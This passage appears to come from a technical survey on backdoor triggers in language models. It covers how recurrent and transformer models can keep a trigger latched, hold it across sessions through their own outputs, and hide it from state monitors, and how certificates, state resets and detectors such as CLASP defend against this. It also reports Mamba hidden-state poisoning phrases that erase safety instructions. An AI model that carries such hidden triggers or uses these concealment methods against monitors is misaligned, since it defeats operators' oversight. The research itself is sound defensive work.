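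Their second theorem shows that fading-memory filters with feedback can track the state of any finite-state machine despite noise, provided the state changes are far enough apart for the feedback to catch up. They construct one filter for each of the machine's states, whose output should be 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. Real filters may differ from these ideal ones by up to 1/4 at any time. Once the loop is closed, the output for the current state is still at least 3/4 and every other output is at most 1/4, except briefly after the machine changes state.

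Errors don't build up, because the ideal filters treat any returning value of 3/4 or more as a 1 and any value of 1/4 or less as a 0. This removes the old error before a new one of at most 1/4 comes in. Choosing a token removes small errors in the same way. Since a trigger needs only two states, noise of this size doesn't prevent a fading-memory system with feedback from remembering one indefinitely.

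Maass and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated circuit of 600 noisy neurons. They trained eight of the neurons to show which of two inputs had the most recent burst of activity, firing for one and staying silent for the other. During training they replaced the feedback with a noisy version of the correct signal, so the neurons learned to correct errors. The circuit then held this bit of information while processing new input, and other outputs could change what they computed based on it. *Persistent Memory in Single Node Delay-Coupled Reservoir Computing* found the same effect in simulations of a different kind of system, where trained feedback made a fading memory practically unlimited.

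### When the model picks tokens at random

The theorem on noise requires errors to have a maximum size. Language models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they can occasionally pick a very unlikely one, just as Gaussian noise can occasionally be very large.

The simplest case is a model with two tokens and a window of one, which repeats the last token except with probability $p$. If we start it once from each token, the difference between the two runs in the probability of either token after $n$ steps is

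$$(1-2p)^n .$$

How long the bit lasts depends heavily on the temperature, the number that the logits are divided by before the softmax. The table is based on an assumed logit lead of 6.9 for the correct token.

| Temperature | Chance of the wrong token | Steps until the gap falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10^{-15}$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 73 |

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved that the prompt eventually stops affecting the output of any language model with a finite context window, if every token always has some chance of appearing. They trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. Its starting text stopped affecting the output after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 steps at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the starting text still affected the output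 after a million steps.

Their bound on the rate of forgetting depends on $\varepsilon$, here the smallest probability of getting from one full window of text to any other in $W$ steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 4,096, there are about $10^{19{,}247}$ possible windows, so $\varepsilon$ is at most about $10^{-19{,}247}$. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for a real model. In practice, how long the bit lasts depends on how reliably the model renews the marker. If the model renews it once per window and fails once in a thousand renewals, the bit lasts about four million tokens on average. Extra copies in each window would make it last longer.

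Zekri and colleagues consider a model that generates text without further input. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) covers systems that also receive outside input at every step, and shows that weak ergodicity gives them the same limit as noisy recurrent networks. Many deployed models fall outside both results because they always take the top token or exclude unlikely ones before choosing. Some windows may then be unreachable from others, so the bit can last forever.

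### More than one bit

Feedback can carry far more than a marker. Schuurmans (2023) pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model with a bounded window is only a finite-state machine, but becomes a universal computer if it can read and write an external memory.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that the model's own text can serve as the memory. The model reads through a window that moves forward from the beginning of a long text, and adds its output to the end. A window of two symbols is enough. With the simplest rule, the model copies each symbol it reads to the end, so the whole text circulates indefinitely, as the marker did. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) extended the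 result to a Llama 4 model and even to untrained recurrent and attention-based models.

These proofs don't apply to an ordinary sliding window, which contains only the latest $W$ tokens and never returns to earlier ones. A model with this window can carry forward only what fits in $W$ tokens, but that is more than enough for a trigger.

Tools can extend a recurrent model's memory in a similar way. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) proved in *To Infinity and Beyond* that state-space models can't accurately solve certain tasks that require very long outputs, because their memory has a fixed size. But with interactive access to external tools and suitable training data, these models can learn to solve any tractable problem at any length.

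### Memory between sessions

According to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), systems typically discard a model's working state when a run ends. When that happens, a latch in a recurrent state and a trigger's row in a transformer's cache both disappear, so anything that lasts longer has to be stored elsewhere.

Some systems discard most of the context even within a single task. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains models to reason in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system starts from a fresh prompt and a short piece of text carried over from it. A trigger that appeared only in an earlier chunk can affect later ones only if the model leaves some sign of it in the carried-over text.

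An agent's saved notes can carry information from one session to another, but a model doesn't need a dedicated memory for this. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) show in *Position* that ordinary outputs can carry it too. The only requirement is that a model eventually reads the output again. This often happens, as when someone asks an assistant to write a program and, days later, asks it to revise the same file. The second request may also come from a different person.

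The new session's input may not contain the trigger. The model only has to respond to the record of it, which might be a few hundred tokens back, so a recurrent model with a short horizon can do this as easily as a transformer. But intervening edits, summaries or translations may damage the record. Salem and colleagues also point out that such a memory is reliable only for adding information. If an item is missing, the model can't distinguish a deletion in an earlier session from an old copy of the text. A record that a trigger has appeared is therefore easier to maintain than one that has to be switched off again, which makes this memory resemble peak-hold.

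In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated backdoors that activate after a delay and rely on an explicit record of past exposures to the trigger.

### The record has to be somewhere

Memory carried in a model's output leaves some trace in the text, whereas a latch in the state can keep a trigger without any visible sign until the hidden behaviour begins. If a model's next output depends only on the last $W$ tokens, and those tokens are the same with and without the trigger, the output has the same probabilities in both cases. The text therefore has to differ somewhere in every stretch of $W$ tokens for the memory to last. Between sessions, the difference has to be kept in a file, a message or some other store that somebody could in principle inspect.

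In hangman, one player chooses a secret word and must answer every guess consistently with it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* proves that an agent whose only memory is the public conversation can't both keep the word secret and answer consistently, because it has nowhere private to store the word.

Someone inspecting the output may still miss the record, because one bit takes up very little of a long text and the inspector usually has no copy of what the model would have written without the trigger. Salem and colleagues conclude that some kinds of record are easy to find and remove, that others are hard to distinguish from ordinary text, and that no single fixed defence works against all of them. Inspection is even harder when a model reasons in vectors, since an operator can save the vectors but can't read them as text.

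## Testing for a distant trigger and clearing it

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. The contraction bound doesn't require that knowledge. If a network's state update is a contraction for every allowed input, no trigger made of allowed inputs can act from beyond the horizon. A *contraction certificate* is a proof that a particular network meets this condition.

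### Certifying that a network forgets

The simplest certificate for a tanh network is a check that its matrix $W$ can't stretch any vector. Some networks fail this check even though they forget quickly. Take two units with

$$h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 2.1. But if we multiply differences in the second unit by ten when measuring distance, each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most 61 per cent of its previous value. Both units stay between $-1$ and $1$, so this distance starts at no more than 20.1, and after 16 steps the two states differ by less than 0.01.

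*Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same idea to certify a matrix with a stretch factor of 1.44. For larger networks, a computer can search for suitable weights. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the requirement as a matrix inequality that standard software can check. It also uses the fact that tanh is increasing, which lets more networks pass. The input doesn't appear in the inequality, so the certificate covers every input. No choice of weights can certify the one-unit latch, because rescaling a single number leaves its factor of 2 unchanged.

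Gated networks are harder to certify because the input controls how much they forget. The conditions for LSTMs and GRUs in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) assume that every input lies between $-1$ and $1$. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so a defender can find its largest input by checking every token. A controller that reads sensors has to clip the readings, because the proof doesn't cover readings outside that range.

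Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues derive something very close to a certified horizon for LSTMs in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025). They define *recovery time* as the number of steps, after two input sequences become identical, until the outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other. Their upper bound on it depends only on the weights and the allowed input range. To compute it, they first bound how far the gates can open, which limits the network's output. Because the output feeds back into the gates, this limit tightens the bound on the gates, and they repeat the calculation. After 20 rounds, all 20 of their randomly initialized test networks met the condition for guaranteed recovery.

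### The cost in useful memory

A certificate's limit on how far back a trigger can act applies equally to legitimate inputs. If nothing older than 500 steps can move the output by 0.01, a user's instruction from 2,000 steps ago can't either. As Miller and Hardt put it, "stable models cannot have long-term memory".

Their condition for LSTMs shows how restrictive a certificate can be. Let $f$ be the largest value any forget gate can reach. In the matrix that feeds the previous output into the forget gates, the absolute values in each row must add up to less than $(1-f)^2$. This limit is 0.01 for $f = 0.9$ and 0.0001 for $f = 0.99$. An LSTM that forgets slowly can therefore pass only if its forget gates almost ignore the previous output. In character-level text prediction, enforcing the condition raised the LSTM's error from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character.

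Yoshihara and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained LSTMs to predict the water level in a pair of connected tanks. A stronger penalty on slow forgetting shortened the recovery time but made the predictions less accurate. They expect accuracy to fall more on tasks that need longer memory.

State-space models with decay factors below one meet the condition more easily, but one slowly decaying channel can extend the certified horizon to millions of tokens. The proof is then still valid, but it rules out hardly any trigger an attacker would want to use.

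### What current verifiers can handle

A trigger makes a large change at a few steps, at an unknown position, in an input of any length. Most verification methods for recurrent networks address a different problem. For example, Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from one input of fixed length and try to prove that small changes at every step can't alter its classification. They tested their method on images converted to sequences and on pen strokes of handwritten digits.

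Another approach is to compute every state the network could reach. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), exact versions work only for small networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that even approximate versions become intractable as the sequence gets longer.

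*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) removes the limit on context length for some state-space models. The method computes an interval guaranteed to contain each number in the state. Suppose that at each step a channel multiplies its old value by a number between 0.89 and 0.91, then adds a number between 0.09 and 0.11. The computed interval settles at 0.78 to 1.22, slightly wider than the true long-run range of 0.82 to 1.22. Once the state is inside the interval, no allowed input can move it out. If the right answer has the highest score for every state in the intervals, it keeps the highest score in a context of any length.

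These certificates don't yet cover arbitrary text. One kind covers a passage repeated any number of times, with small changes in each copy. Another covers every text made from a chosen set of tokens, but in Xie and Alanwar's tests it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. They tested only small models.

In their trained gated networks, the intervals widened to their maximum within a few dozen tokens. They also constructed an LSTM that contracts but whose intervals never become narrow. So a network that a verifier can't certify may still forget earlier inputs.

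Xie and Alanwar also found that training Mamba for robustness on short texts barely tests what its slowest channels can do, because a channel that decays slowly also builds up slowly. With a decay factor of 0.99999, a channel moves only 0.5 per cent of the way to its final value in 500 tokens, but nearly all the way in a million. Adding the long-context certificate to the training objective worked for small models of a simpler recurrent design, which kept over 80 per cent accuracy on one task, but two of three Mamba models fell below 78 per cent.

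### Comparing full and shortened histories

A defender without a certificate can still test for forgetting by comparing the model's outputs on full and shortened texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did this with a measure called Effective Remembrance, which they averaged over many texts. The method works on any architecture and doesn't require access to the weights, but it measures forgetting only on the texts tested.

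Suppose removing the old part of an ordinary text changes the model's output probabilities by 0.001. One text in a million contains a trigger in its old part, and removing it changes the output completely, by 1. The average over all texts is

$$0.999999 \times 0.001 + 0.000001 \times 1 \approx 0.001001,$$

compared with 0.001 for a clean model. No practical test would detect that difference, yet the trigger has its full effect whenever it appears.

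Looking at the largest change instead of the average helps only if the trigger is in the sample. If one text in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 texts has a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance takes about three million texts. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens, which is far too many to try.

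A better test for recurrent models is to start the model from two different states, feed it the same ordinary text both times and check whether the outputs converge. This would expose the one-unit latch without the trigger, because its positive and negative states stay apart on ordinary inputs. Miller and Hardt's search for the pair of states that contracts least is a more systematic version of this test.

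In a large network, such a test can easily miss a latch. Suppose a latch switches on only when ten particular units are all above 0.5. If the tester picks each unit's value at random between $-1$ and $1$, the chance that all ten exceed 0.5 is about one in a million. If the test does find two states that stay apart, the cause may be ordinary long-term memory rather than a latch.

### Resetting the state or cutting the context

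A defender can also remove a possible trigger without finding it. Resetting a recurrent model's state to its starting value erases whatever the state recorded. With a transformer, the defender has to discard the whole key-value cache and have the model reread only the text worth keeping. Deleting just the trigger's row isn't enough, because the model computed later rows while it could attend to the trigger, and those rows may carry its effect.

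Anything the model wrote after the trigger appeared, including saved notes and a summary made just before the reset, may contain a record of the trigger, so the operator has to clear that text too.

A reset also removes legitimate information, such as a user's earlier instruction not to delete any files. The operator can reload fixed instructions from a trusted copy, but what the user said during the session is harder to restore. Keeping the user's exact words is safer than having the model summarize them, provided the trigger wasn't in those words.

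A reset leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the next trigger works as well as the first. Regular resets limit how long each trigger lasts, but that may not be enough. Suppose the operator resets the model every 1,000 steps, and the harmful action comes 50 steps after a trigger that appears at a random time. In 95 per cent of cases, no reset happens between the trigger and the action. Resets work much better against triggers that must last a long time, or whose parts appear far apart.

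### Inputs that make Mamba forget

Text can also clear a model's memory. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that some short phrases make Mamba lose information it read earlier. The phrases work without a backdoor because they exploit Mamba's decay factors, which depend on the input. For example, six consecutive tokens with a decay factor of 0.1 reduce the old state to a millionth of its size, while the last token adds its own content at full strength.

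The RoBench-25 benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions about a scientific abstract after reading other text. It has 120 abstracts from a 2025 conference, each with two questions, one whose answer is "true" and one "false". In the main experiment, the prompt contained the target abstract, then one of seven phrases or nothing, then six unrelated abstracts and the questions. Each abstract served as the target once for every phrase. The score is 0 for accuracy no better than guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

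| Model | Type | No phrase | Average with a phrase | Lowest with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Mamba and attention | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba lost more than 60 per cent of its score on average, but its score was low to begin with. It answered 61.5 per cent of questions correctly without a phrase, averaged over all the prompt formats tested, when guessing would give 50. Five of the seven phrases reduced this by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect.

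The comparison with transformers is also imperfect. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba but scored close to zero even without a phrase, so adding one could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3 scored well without a phrase and continued to do so with one, but it had extra training in following instructions, which Mamba lacked. The argument that Mamba's architecture is responsible therefore depends partly on the analysis of its state update.

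Mamba's accuracy might have dropped because the model was following phrases that told it to forget. To test this, Le Mercier and colleagues compared two phrases of the same form. The phrase about deleting the information reduced accuracy by 7.5 points, and the phrase about keeping it reduced accuracy by 5.4. Instruction-following can therefore explain only a small part of the effect.

Jamba withstood all seven phrases, even though seven eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks, probably because attention gave it another way to access the original text. But another input, which wasn't ordinary language, reduced both Jamba and Pythia, a pure transformer, to guessing, so the loss of recurrent memory can't be the whole explanation.

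In a separate test, the researchers hid instructions in the text a model was processing. When they added similar phrases before the hidden instruction, an attack success score rose from 0.490 to 0.743 for Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, but fell from 0.272 to 0.165 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Attention therefore preserved Jamba's access to facts but did not fully protect it from manipulation.

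An outsider who controls part of the input can shorten a state-space model's memory. Other text in the input may erase a trigger long before its horizon, and may also erase a safety instruction. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that an agent could forget its access restrictions or which information it must keep confidential.

A defender could in principle use such text to erase a trigger, but a reset is more reliable. Erasing phrases work only on channels that respond to them, and an attacker may have trained the channel that holds the trigger to respond only to the trigger. Repeating important instructions after each untrusted document is probably more useful. A reminder of the target abstract just before the questions raised Mamba's average score with an erasing phrase from 0.091 to 0.165, but a warning at the start of the prompt lowered its score without a phrase from 0.242 to 0.192.

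### Monitoring the state

The same group, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), built a detector for these phrases in *CLASP*. They trained a classifier on the outputs of Mamba's blocks, which often jump when the model reads such a phrase. On résumés with phrases inserted at random places, the detector achieved an F1 score of 99.3 per cent for whole documents. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector averaged 91.6 per cent on phrases with a structure unlike any in its training data.

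CLASP checks each token independently of the others, so it can catch a disturbance as it happens but can't tell whether the state has stayed changed. A backdoor trigger that switches a latch might not cause such a disturbance, and the researchers didn't test that case.

Yang and colleagues found that some cells in their backdoored LSTM agent stayed shifted, and they proposed a monitor to detect this. It would learn the normal range of each cell, then alert the user or reset the state when a cell left that range.

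The record of a trigger can be hard to find because it needn't look unusual in any single cell. If it is spread over 1,000 cells and each shifts by a tenth of its normal variation, no cell will stand out. But if the cells vary independently, the model can still use the record, because a readout that adds up the shifts in the right directions gets a signal about three times as large as the noise.

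A more basic difficulty is that ordinary long-term memory looks the same as a stored trigger. If a user asks at the start of a conversation for every answer in French, a recurrent model has to change something in its state and keep it changed, just as it would for a trigger. The two differ in what the change makes the model do later, which testers can't tell from the change's size and duration.

False alarms could far outnumber real ones. If one session in 100,000 contains a trigger and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Resetting the state at every alarm would erase honest users' instructions in those 1,000 sessions.

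A shifted component is more useful as a starting point for an experiment like the one in which Yang and colleagues overwrote such cells. An investigator could save the state, return one component to its usual value and run the model again from the same point. If the answers change from French to English, the component probably stores the user's request for French. If the agent instead stops sending files to an address nobody mentioned, the investigator has found something that no visible instruction explains. This works only if the hidden behaviour shows up during the test, and a backdoor may activate only in a situation the investigator doesn't think to try.
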